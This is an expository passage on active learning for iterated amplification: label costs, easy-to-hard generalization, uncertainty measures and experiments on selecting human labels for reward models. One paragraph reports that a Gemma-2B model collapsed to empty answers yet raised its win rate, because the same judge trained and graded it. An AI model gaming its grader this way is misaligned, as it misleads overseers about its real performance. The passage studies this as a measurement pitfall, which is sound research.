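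The full-tree models had also trained on all the earlier labels, so the extra labels from the rest of the tree brought little visible benefit. The last and largest full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues offer several possible reasons:

- They had done little tuning of the training settings for the largest model, because each run was expensive.
- Labels on higher nodes were noisier. Labelers agreed with one another less when they judged the input summaries to be less coherent.
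- Drawing the depth first meant that only about a third of the tasks in the last stage of training were leaves, although leaves are by far the most common task when the model summarizes a book.

The last of these has some support. The best full-tree model did better than the best first-subtree model at higher nodes and worse at lower ones, and the two did about equally well on whole books. But the disappointing final model was worse at every level, which a shift of effort from low nodes to high ones wouldn't explain. Wu and colleagues couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck in a single run, so this is weak evidence that labeling high nodes does harm.

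#### What the labels cost

A labeler took over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it. Wu and colleagues estimated that this was more than 50 times the work of labeling one node. In the time spent on 100,000 node labels, labelers could have written at most 2,000 whole-book summaries.

This compares only the human time each label takes, and nobody tested a model trained on 2,000 whole-book summaries. Splitting the task saves human time only because the model does almost all the nodes. A leaf demonstration took about 6.5 minutes, so a person who did all 220 nodes at that speed would need about 24 hours, nearly twice as long as reading the whole book and summarizing it.

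The study also compared the two kinds of label, using a smaller model and only the first leaves. Comparing summaries three at a time took 1.8 minutes per comparison, including a share of the reading time. Wu and colleagues used the comparisons for *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries out summaries and learns to produce ones that a reward model scores highly.

| Labels | Approximate human time | Result |
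|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,080 hours | About equal to the row below |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 690 hours | About equal to the row above |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,170 hours | Worse than the row below |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,380 hours | Clearly better than the row above |

The hours in the table are the number of labels multiplied by the average time per label. They are a reason to start with demonstrations and add comparisons once the model writes passable summaries. Counting bits per second would have been a reason to continue with demonstrations instead, because a comparison carries at most one bit of information and a demonstration may carry thousands.

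Wu and colleagues chose ad hoc to go from the first leaves to the first subtree to the full tree, moving to the next stage when the model seemed "good enough". They didn't compare this order with labeling the full tree from the start or with picking nodes by how uncertain the model is, so none of this shows that it is the best order. They list better-founded orders of training as an open question.

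### How much harm an error does

Labelers in the book study judged each summary only against its direct inputs. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A labeler one level up sees that summary but not the chapter, so they would have no reason to object if the next summary repeated the mistake. Errors low in the tree can therefore go uncorrected however many labels are collected higher up, so a rule for choosing which questions to label should take into account how far each error spreads.

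How often the model gets a subquestion wrong is a different quantity from how much harm its errors do. Suppose one subquestion comes up in 30% of trees and the model gets it wrong 5% of the time, while another comes up in 1% of trees and the model gets it wrong half the time. A rule that looks for likely errors will send the rare one to the human. But the expected share of trees that a subquestion q spoils is

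h(q) = u(q) × e(q) × s(q),

where u is the share of trees that use it, e is the error rate when they do, and s is the chance that an error there makes the final answer wrong. If s is 1 for both, the common subquestion spoils 15 trees in every 1,000 and the rare one spoils 5.

This calculation assumes that each subquestion comes up at most once in a tree, that no other error has already spoiled the tree, and that all wrong final answers are equally bad. It also assumes that s is the same for both subquestions, which will often be false. In multiplication, s is close to 1, but in a comparison of transit designs, a cost estimate that is 5% too high may leave the same design ahead. If errors in the common subquestion changed the final answer only a fifth of the time, they would spoil 3 trees in 1,000, and the rare subquestion would do more harm. A program could estimate s without human help by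 swapping in a different plausible subanswer, rerunning the steps above it, and checking whether the final answer changes.

The best place for the next label also depends on how easily errors can be removed. If a label on q removes a fraction r(q) of its errors and takes c(q) responses, its value per response is h(q) × r(q) / c(q). Suppose the rare subquestion goes wrong because H' has learned one thing wrong, and a single label corrects it. That label saves 5 trees in 1,000. If the common subquestion's errors are scattered slips, and one more label removes a hundredth of them, it saves 0.15 in 1,000. The label should then go to the rare subquestion, even though its errors do less harm. Neither the 2018 experiments nor the book study measured r, which is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate.

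Random selection already accounts for how often a subquestion comes up. Over 1,000 trees, the common subquestion appears 300 times and the rare one 10 times, so random selection picks the common one 30 times as often. A rule that ranks every appearance by its chance of error puts all 10 appearances of the rare subquestion ahead of all 300 of the common one. If labels remove errors about equally well for both subquestions, that rule can do worse than random selection.

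### Whether labels on easy questions carry over to hard ones

If a model that learns from easy questions also improves on hard ones, people can label mostly near the leaves. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave an influential early answer. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model gets from easy data:

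(E − U) / (H − U).

E, H and U are accuracies on hard questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and with no training. If these are 48%, 50% and 40%, easy data gives 80% of the benefit of hard data. On four sets of science, mathematics and trivia questions, Hase and colleagues usually found that it gave between 70% and 100%. Easy data often did better than hard data when they assumed that hard labels cost twice as much, and it could also do better when they assumed that hard labels were wrong twice as often.

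The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. For college science questions, it was 74% after training on eighth-grade questions and 57% after training on third-grade questions. The models had very little to learn from, often just ten worked examples in a prompt, and Hase and colleagues think the examples drew out knowledge the models already had. A model does not already know how much delay an overseer thinks justifies a costlier tram line.

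Later results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, based on how thousands of language models had answered them. They then trained models on one level at a time. The gains were largest on neighboring levels and smaller on more distant ones, and sometimes the model did worse than it had before training. Each level had few questions (about 130 in the grade-school mathematics dataset), so larger training sets might do better.

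Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for models. So although the leaves in amplification are easy for a person by design, some may still be hard for the model.

Which questions are most useful to label also depends on the training method. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, found that training on the hardest tenth of their questions produced gains of up to 47%, against 3% to 15% for easy ones. They used a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question it always gets right. Labeling the hardest questions is difficult in amplification because a person can't answer them directly.

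*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports training on 802 small graph problems. Reinforcement learning and most of the other methods improved results on larger graphs, but plain supervised training on answers did not. H' learns by plain imitation, so it may also fail to generalize to larger problems.

However, a hard question in amplification is often a larger tree of familiar steps, and models handle that case much better. Yang and colleagues trained their recursive model to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), using calculations of up to 595 tokens. On calculations one and a half to two times that long, it was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a model of the same size that read the whole calculation as one text. Beyond five times the training length, the recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4%, and some individual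 subproblems were longer than any it had trained on.

The book study fits this pattern. Every node in its tree poses almost the same task, shortening a text, so labels from the first subtree carried over to the rest. In a transit question, the value judgments come mostly in the combining steps near the top. Labels on cost estimates near the leaves would not teach H' to make those judgments, so some of the labels have to go to the top steps, once the subanswers are good enough to combine. A designer who is unsure how different the levels are could have the overseer label a few dozen randomly chosen top steps and compare the labels with the responses from H'.

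## Uncertainty and disagreement as reasons to ask the human

Without correct answers to compare against, a program can't measure how often the model gets a subquestion wrong. It can instead look for signs of error that require no human time, such as a model's low confidence in its own answer or disagreement between several models. These signs can be misleading, because a model may be unsure for reasons that no label would remove, and several models may be confident in the same wrong answer.

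### Four scores

Take the question whether a costlier tram line is worth it for the delays it would prevent, and suppose the model gives each possible answer y a probability p(y). *Least-confidence selection* picks the questions on which the model's most probable answer has the lowest probability, so the score is

1 − max p(y).

*Entropy* takes account of all the answers, not just the most probable one:

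H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Least confidence and entropy always rank yes-or-no questions in the same order, but they can differ when there are three possible answers. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 get the same least-confidence score as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but the entropies are 1 bit and 1.5 bits.

The other two scores need a *committee*, which is several models trained for the same task. Suppose N members give "yes" the probabilities p₁ to p_N, and the average is p̄. The *committee variance* is

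(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²,

and the *expected information gain* is

H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ),

which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, started from the amount by which a label should reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Calculating that directly means updating the model for every possible reply to every candidate question. They showed that the formula above gives the same result from the current predictions alone.

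A committee of four shows how the scores differ:

| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Least confidence | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of members | Variance | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.20 | 0.71 bits |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 | 0 |

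The average is 0.5 in both of the top rows, so least confidence and entropy score those two questions the same. But a label is much more informative for the question on which the members disagree. Suppose the program starts by giving each member a 25% chance of being the right model, or 2 bits of uncertainty. If the human answers "yes", the chances become 47.5% for each member that gave 0.95 and 2.5% for each of the others. That leaves 1.29 bits, so the label has supplied 0.71 bits of information. When all four members give 0.5, their chances stay at 25% whatever the human answers, so the label supplies no information about which member is right.

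### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty that more labels would remove. *Aleatoric uncertainty* remains however many labels the human gives, for example because people disagree. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes the example of a weather forecaster who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% but be very unsure of that figure because data is lacking. More data would help the forecaster refine the 20% estimate, but it wouldn't help predict whether it will rain when the forecaster is already sure the chance is 50%.

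Rearranging the formula for expected information gain splits the total into these two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ) + expected information gain

total = aleatoric + epistemic

The split committee's total entropy of 1 bit is 0.29 aleatoric and 0.71 epistemic, while the 1 bit for the committee that gives 0.5 throughout is all aleatoric. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this as the standard decomposition for active learning. Variance divides in the same way, and the split committee's total of 0.25 is 0.0475 aleatoric and 0.2025 epistemic.

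Variance and expected information gain can rank questions differently. Two ensemble members that give "yes" probabilities of 0.01 and 0.21 have the same variance as two that give 0.4 and 0.6, but about three times the expected information gain. If "yes" means that a bridge will fail, a designer would probably want the human to look at the question with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.21 first.

Choosing questions by total uncertainty can waste labels. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which this approach repeatedly queries points near the boundary between two answers, or points with noisy replies. If the overseer has no settled preference between two tram routes, for example, the human could keep getting questions about them while the model learns very little.

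### What a human label can settle in amplification

In amplification, a doubtful final answer can have several causes, and the overseer can remove only some of them:

| What is uncertain | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| X's answer | Is 84 × 19 equal to 1,596 or 1,496? | More training for X on answers that H' and X produce |
| How the overseer would split the question | Is 300 × 19 or 384 × 20 the next thing to ask? | A human label, unless the overseer uses both |
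| How the overseer would combine the subanswers | Are fewer delays worth the extra cost? | A human label, if the overseer has a settled view |

Uncertainty about X's answer is epistemic, since training would remove it, but the labels for that training don't have to come from a person. The exception is a leaf that X and H' have not yet learned. H' has no subanswers to work from there, so it needs the overseer's own answer. The overseer can't supply some facts, however. Nobody can settle next year's passenger numbers by labeling a question about them, and a program should look up the timetable rather than ask a person to remember it.

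A committee may disagree about how to split a question simply because several good splits exist. If the overseer splits 384 × 19 by asking for 300 × 19 half the time and 384 × 20 the other half, a well-trained H' gives each a probability of 0.5, and further labels won't change that. A designer could remove the uncertainty by telling the overseer always to split by the leading digit, but there is little reason to if both splits lead to the right product.

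The combining steps, which carry the overseer's value judgments, are also where people are most likely to disagree. A program might be able to predict that disagreement from the subanswers. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested a system that judges whether online comments are toxic by asking smaller questions about each one. Given one comment that people disagreed about and one that they didn't, the spread of the answers to six questions about types of toxicity was larger for the disputed comment about 75% of the time. For three questions about sarcasm, coded language and the target of the comment, the figure was 52%, close to chance. So the spread only helps if the subquestions cover the things people disagree about. For a disputed tram line, a second overseer's opinion or a written policy would help more than another label from the same person.

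Ambiguous wording is another source of aleatoric uncertainty. "What does design A cost?" could mean the cost to build it or to own it over thirty years, and X receives only the subquestion, not the reason for asking it. More labels on that subquestion would not resolve the ambiguity, but the overseer could resolve it by asking a clearer question one level up. Uncertainty that is aleatoric when X answers the subquestion can therefore be reduced by improving how the parent question is split. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes measuring ambiguity by the different ways of reading a question rather than by the spread of a model's answers, because that spread also reflects gaps in the model's knowledge.

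A program can find out which model is making an answer uncertain by changing one model at a time. Suppose it has two versions of H' and two of X. If both versions of H' lead to 7,296 with one X and to 7,196 with the other, the disagreement comes entirely from X, and the program doesn't need to ask the human. If the answer changes with H' instead, the program finds the split or combination on which the two versions differ and sends it to the human. A committee of H' models should also take less compute than a committee of X models, since H' has the smaller task.

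### The gap between direct and amplified answers

Amplification also produces a signal that needs no committee. For any question, the program can compare X's direct answer with the answer that H' and X reach together by splitting the question. Training already requires the amplified answer, so the comparison takes no human time and at most one extra call to X. No published experiment with iterated amplification appears to have used this comparison to choose human labels, so the case for it, and most of the case against it, rests on reasoning and on results from related methods.

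If answers are numbers, the gap is X's error minus the amplified system's error. The two can differ for several reasons, and they can also cancel:

| X's direct answer to 384 × 19 | Amplified answer | Gap | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,196 | 7,296 | 100 | X hasn't learned this product yet |
| 7,296 | 7,196 | 100 | X returned 1,496 for 84 × 19 |
| 7,296 | 6,456 | 840 | H' asked for 84 × 9 instead of 84 × 19 |
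| 7,196 | 7,196 | 0 | X made the same slip on 384 × 19 and on 84 × 19 |

Only errors by H' need a human label, and the size of the gap between X's answer and the amplified system's doesn't identify them. Most gaps probably come from X, because X is always still learning. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, X could still differ from the amplified system on up to 15% of questions when training moved on to larger problems. If all of those questions had gone to the overseer, most of the labels would probably have matched what H' already did.

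Training also closes the gap between X's answer and the amplified answer, even when the amplified answer is wrong. If H' keeps asking for 84 × 9, X will learn to answer 6,456, and the gap will be zero even though the product is wrong. A program that uses this signal should therefore record the gap before X trains on the question. Recording it then still won't catch an error that X has already learned from similar questions.

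Reinforcement learning has a close mathematical parallel. There, a *value function* predicts the total future reward from a given situation. Researchers often check it by comparing its prediction with the next reward plus its own prediction for the next situation, and the difference is called the Bellman error. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, showed that the Bellman error equals

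error now − γ × expected error at the next step,

where γ, the discount factor, is a number just below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a value function that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 1. Random errors of plus or minus 1 produce an average Bellman error of the same size. Fujimoto and colleagues also show that a Bellman error of zero in every situation does guarantee a correct value function. But if the check leaves out even one relevant situation, infinitely many wrong functions can pass it.

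The same reasoning applies to a tree of questions. If the leaf answers are right, H' splits and combines correctly, and the gap is zero on every question, then X must be right at every level of the tree. This argument fails if even one subquestion is unchecked. It also depends on H' being correct, which the human labels are supposed to ensure.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence from outside amplification that a gap of this kind can reveal errors. Nine language models were given 1,433 questions that need several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Each model answered each question directly, and then through a series of subquestions. In one version, the model saw only the current subquestion, much as X does. When the two answers differed, the direct answer was often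 wrong, and checking for such disagreement detected errors better than standard measures of uncertainty.

The gap between a model's direct answers and its answers through subquestions will probably be less useful in amplification, for two reasons. Madhwal and colleagues checked every split by hand, so no difference could come from a bad split, the kind of failure a human label is best at correcting. They also didn't train the models to reproduce the answers they reached through subquestions, which would have removed many of the differences. Even when there is a gap, it doesn't show which answer to trust. On the hardest set of questions, GPT-5.1 got 53.9% right directly and 46.1% when it answered one subquestion at a time.

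Running the slow process for longer doesn't always expose a shared error either. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes positions where a Go program still missed the correct move after a search of one billion visits.

### The fast-and-slow proposal

Evans and colleagues suggest two ways for a program to choose between a fast process, X's quick answer, and a slow process, amplification. A model could learn to choose from training runs in which the program always carries out both processes. Alternatively, X could be *calibrated*, so that, for example, answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The program would then run the slow process whenever X's confidence was low enough.

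A simple calculation shows where the threshold might lie. Suppose X has confidence c, the slow process is right with probability a and takes n calls, and a wrong answer does as much harm as L wasted calls. The slow process is worth running when

(a − c) × L > n.

With a = 0.98, L = 100 and n = 10, the program should run it whenever c is below 0.88.

This was a project outline, not an experiment. Evans and colleagues said in June 2019 that they were not working on it and were looking for collaborators. They suggested testing it on mathematics and program execution, and comparing it with methods that use a fixed amount of computation and simple rules that use more on harder problems. In their one sentence on active learning, they suggest picking problems that are "more informative about the objective".

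Calibrated confidence isn't enough if we want to add the human as a third, slowest process and call on them when the other two are unsure. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no reason to choose one question over another.

Confidence also measures total uncertainty, both aleatoric and epistemic. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained models to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. The predictions were reasonably well calibrated, but having people label the comparisons the models were least confident about did not clearly beat choosing comparisons at random. They suspect that the aleatoric part varied so much between comparisons that it obscured the epistemic part. Low confidence in X is a good reason to spend more computation,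 but the decision to ask the human should be based on H'.

### The argument for asking where models disagree

The argument for choosing the human's questions by disagreement assumes that errors show up as disagreement, that a program can measure the disagreement that labels would remove, and that labeling questions with such disagreement improves answers to other questions. Each assumption holds often enough to make the method attractive, but each can fail.

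#### Errors show up as disagreement

Models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both got wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models on another set of questions, it was 42%, where random choice would give 13%. When both models were wrong, more accurate models were more likely to agree, even if they came from different companies. Versions of H' are likely to be even more alike, since they all learn from the same overseer's labels.

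*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

This is a serious problem for voting, but less of one for choosing questions, because the models can still disagree when the majority is wrong. The majority was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%, so about nine in ten of the majority's errors had at least one dissenter with the right answer. Disagreement is less useful than this suggests, because weak models also dissent when the majority is right. Even 15 random guessers would all be wrong on only 1.3% of questions with four options.

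Asking one model the same question repeatedly is a weaker test because it shows only how much that model's own answers vary. In the formula above, a committee with one member always has an expected information gain of zero. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the difficult science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

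Comparing answers from different models can catch some of these confident errors. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) used five models of similar size from different developers. They measured how much a model's answers differed from the other models' answers, then subtracted how much its own answers differed from one another. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, this score was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. It was most informative on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation, so it may help more with a question like 84 × 19 than with a judgment about trams.

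#### A program can measure the disagreement that labels would remove

A committee can agree because none of its members has learned anything. Suppose four versions of H' have never seen a question about night buses, and all four give "yes" a probability of 0.5. The formula then classifies the full one bit of uncertainty as aleatoric and none as epistemic. But if the overseer has a firm view on night buses, a few labels would remove almost all of that uncertainty. It is right to skip such a question only if the members give 0.5 because they have learned that the overseer's replies are evenly divided.

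*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that expected information gain is only an estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, and that the estimate can be far off. It can still be useful for choosing data, because it comes closer to measuring what the next label would reveal about the model's parameters. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a result that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty become almost random when aleatoric uncertainty is substantial, which is when a designer most needs to separate the two.

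The choice of committee members also matters. Gleave and Irving also tried committee variance, which again did not beat random choice, probably because the members, all fine-tuned from one language model, were too similar. Starting from several different language models should help, but it takes more compute. Members can also appear to disagree when they word the same split differently, such as "find 300 × 19" and "find 19 × 300".

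#### A label there improves answers elsewhere

A label can provide a lot of information that doesn't help answer the questions people care about. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example, in which a model has to predict a curve between 0 and 1, and a program measures the curve at M points spaced M apart. As M grows, the information about the whole curve increases without limit, while the information about the part between 0 and 1 falls to zero. Larger pools of unlabeled examples can make this problem worse in practice, because they contain more unusual cases for the selection rule to pick.

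In amplification, a question about a cable car over a frozen harbor might come up only once. Versions of H' would probably disagree about it, since none was trained on anything similar. A label would settle their disagreement but might do nothing to improve their predictions on questions about trams.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose a different score, the *expected predictive information gain*. It measures how much the label on a question q should reveal, on average, about the answer to another question q*, drawn at random from the questions that matter:

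E[ I(y; y* | q, q*) ].

Here y and y* are the two answers, and I is the information one gives about the other. Suppose the cable-car label supplies 0.7 bits about a step that makes up one in 10,000 of the steps H' will face, and nothing about any other. Its score is 0.00007 bits. A label on how to weigh cost against delay that supplies 0.05 bits about each step in a tenth of the steps H' will face scores 0.005 bits, about 70 times as much.

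To use this score, the designer would need to sample the steps that H' faces and refresh the sample as X improves and the subanswers change. The program would also need to estimate how a reply to one step would change the predictions for another. It makes that estimate from the same committee, so if every version of H' wrongly treats trams and cable cars as unrelated, the score will have the same error.

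## Selected labels compared with random ones in experiments

The published comparisons of selected and random labels come from models, mostly reward models, trained on human judgments without amplification. In those experiments, each label directly trains the model that the researchers test, whereas in amplification a label affects X only through H'.

A gain from selection carries over only if a program can find the errors of H' without an answer key and correcting one error improves H' on other questions. The improvement in H' also has to improve X, which it won't if most wrong answers come from X's own mistakes on smaller questions.

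### Early results with committees

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used people's comparisons of short video clips to train simulated robots and Atari players. Several reward models each learned from a different random sample of the comparisons. The program drew many pairs of clips from the latest behavior, had each model predict which clip the person would prefer, and sent the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

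"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared selecting questions by disagreement among its reward models with selecting them at random. A program that knew the true score gave the labels, 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game. Selecting by disagreement, which the paper describes as a crude approximation, made results worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving later found that it helped on about three quarters of the tasks. Each result averaged only three to five runs, so some of the differences between tasks may be chance.

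The same experiments showed that labels need to be collected throughout training, as the model changes. When all the labels came from the start of training, one Pong player learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and its rallies were extremely long. Anyone designing a selection rule for amplification should therefore first make sure that the labels cover recent questions.

Gleave and Irving used real human labels to train a reward model with 417 million parameters on 4,096 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For each label, the program drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of 92,858 and picked the one with the highest score. The three scoring rules were least confidence, committee variance, and the reward given by a randomly picked committee member. Over five runs, none of these rules was significantly better than choosing comparisons at random.

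They then checked whether the committee disagreed most where it was most wrong. To estimate the right probabilities, they trained one reward model on all the human labels and used its predictions in place of people's answers. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members, and the highest was 0.36, with 42 members. A correlation of 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the comparisons exactly by error, and 0 would mean no relation.

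Gleave and Irving suspect that the committee members, which all started as copies of one language model, were too alike. Only the final layer was initialized randomly for each member, and each member trained on a different random half of the labels. Staying close to the original model also lets a reward model learn from few labels, so there is a trade-off between this and having a committee whose disagreements are useful for choosing what to label.

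The weak correlation is probably only part of the explanation. If disagreement and error both followed bell curves, picking the comparison with the most disagreement out of 16 should still have given the committee errors about 0.6 standard deviations above average, even with a correlation of 0.36. A perfect measure would have given 1.8.

But there was little room for a better choice of 4,096 labels to improve the results. A model of the same size trained on the whole pool agreed with the labelers on only about 62% of test comparisons, and guessing would give 50%.

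### Judging single steps of reasoning

In the work most similar to labeling nodes of a subquestion tree, a labeler marks each step of a written solution as right or wrong. A *process reward model* learns to predict these marks.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. They mostly chose solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The reward model had to have scored at least one step in each of these incorrectly, so labels on them were likely to improve it more than labels on solutions with obvious errors.

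"Let's Verify Step by Step" estimates that labeling selected solutions is about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling random ones. Human labels would have cost too much for this comparison, so a large reward model trained on human labels provided the labels for training much smaller models. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen for labeling, 80% were the most convincing ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest.

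The advantage seemed to shrink when the program took 200 of the 1,000 solutions to each problem. Lightman and colleagues think that taking so many left too little variety. They also tried retraining the selector as labels came in, but this was unstable for reasons they couldn't find, and the resulting models were no better. That is a concern for amplification because H' and X change throughout training, and a selector would have to change with them.

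The larger obstacle is that this rule needs an answer key, which exists for school mathematics problems but not for the questions amplification is meant for. One could instead use the gap between X's direct answer and the amplified answer, but it is a much less reliable sign that something is wrong.

In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected solutions to label without using an answer key. The labels came from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Their reward model had a committee of many final layers, or *heads*, on top of one shared network. The program checked each solution up to the first step that the heads judged wrong. It requested a label if, at any of those steps, the heads' average prediction was less than 95% confident or their predictions had a standard deviation above 0.005.

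A model trained on half of a pool of 100,000 solutions, selected for labeling by this rule, matched a model trained on the whole pool. Both reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.673. A model trained on a randomly chosen half scored 3.3 points lower. Using either test of uncertainty alone worked less well than using both.

In a second experiment, the rule kept 563,030 of just over a million solutions. Duan and colleagues randomly drew 256,000 of the kept solutions and another 256,000 from the whole pool, then trained a model on each set. The model trained on the kept solutions was consistently better. Because the two sets were the same size, this is good evidence that the kept solutions were more useful for training.

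Duan and colleagues tuned the rule by trying twelve pairs of thresholds and picking the best. Doing this in amplification would require a set of trusted labels on which to compare the pairs. But most of the twelve beat random choice, so the gain doesn't depend on finding exactly the right pair.

This result complicates Gleave and Irving's diagnosis, because selection worked even though heads on one shared network have more in common than separate copies of one language model. Duan and colleagues kept the heads apart by giving each different random starting values and penalizing it for moving far from them. The threshold was only half a percentage point (0.005), so tiny differences between heads were enough to trigger a label. Selection may have worked because a step in a calculation is usually either right or wrong, while a preference between two summaries is often a matter of taste.

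### Preferences between whole answers

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from selection when training language models on preferences. The experiments used online direct preference optimization, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge compares two of them, and the model trains on the result without a separate reward model. Each setting used 10,000 comparisons, all judged by models. The trained models had at most 7 billion parameters.

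The selection rule first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then picked the pairs of answers to those prompts with the largest difference in predicted quality. The reported results on a task about harmless answers cover three models with four judges each, or twelve combinations. The *win rate* is the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. By average win rate, selection was ahead in six combinations and random choice in the other six. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random choice was ahead for all three models, and for one of them its win rate was 85%, compared with 66% for selection.

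Selection did seem to prevent some training failures. Under two of the judges, Gemma-2B lost an average of 10 to 12 percentage points on standard tests of ability with random choice, but almost nothing with selection. The three random runs differed widely, with some collapsing and others not. Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar gap under one of those judges, but the gaps were about 3 points or less in the other combinations of model and judge.

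Gemma-2B collapsed into giving an empty answer to every prompt in a sample of 16, yet its win rate rose above 70% because the same judge was used to train and grade it. This could also happen in a selection experiment in amplification if H' graded the results, so the overseer needs to label some of the test questions.

Oh and colleagues also object that selection lengthened each training cycle from 9 seconds to 181. This objection is strong when a model gives the labels but much weaker when people do, because three minutes of computing costs less than paying a person for the time needed to read a hard question.

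The negative result covers only one selection rule, and it may not be a good one. A pair with a large predicted difference is one where the model already has a firm view. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend almost the opposite. Suppose a program estimates that one answer is better than another by 3, give or take 2. For a second pair, it estimates a difference of 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the program already knows which answer is better. For the second pair, it doesn't. Zhao and Jun score each pair by

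margin of error − |estimated difference|,

which gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. In their tests on real and artificial preference data, choosing pairs this way improved on existing selection methods.

Their score makes sense if the aim is to predict every preference correctly. An overseer may care less about near-ties, because choosing the slightly worse of two almost equal tram routes does little harm. People are also likely to label such pairs least consistently.

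Whether selection helps also depends on how the program estimates uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random versions of several methods for learning a reward model. Selection clearly beat random choice with a committee of networks and with two other methods. It failed with *dropout*, which imitates a committee by switching off random parts of a single network, so a designer who tried only dropout could easily have concluded that selection doesn't work. With the paper's new method, selection only matched random choice.

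### Dividing the labels between people and models

A model can also label everything first, and people can then correct the doubtful cases. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label two sets of comparisons, one of dialogues with an assistant and one of summaries. They trained a reward model on those labels and ranked the comparisons by how strongly it agreed with each label.

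Strong agreement usually meant that GPT-4o's label was right. Where the reward model strongly disagreed, the program reversed the label without asking anyone. People labeled the next most doubtful comparisons, a new reward model trained on the corrected data, and the process repeated. People ended up labeling 6% of the dialogues and 7% of the summaries. Xu and colleagues then trained a language model on each version of the labels, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet judging its win rate against the model they started from:

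| Labels used for training | Win rate, dialogues | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with selected human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The selected labels did better than an equal number of random ones, and even better than having people label everything. Xu and colleagues think this is because their method filters out noisy labels, including some that people gave.

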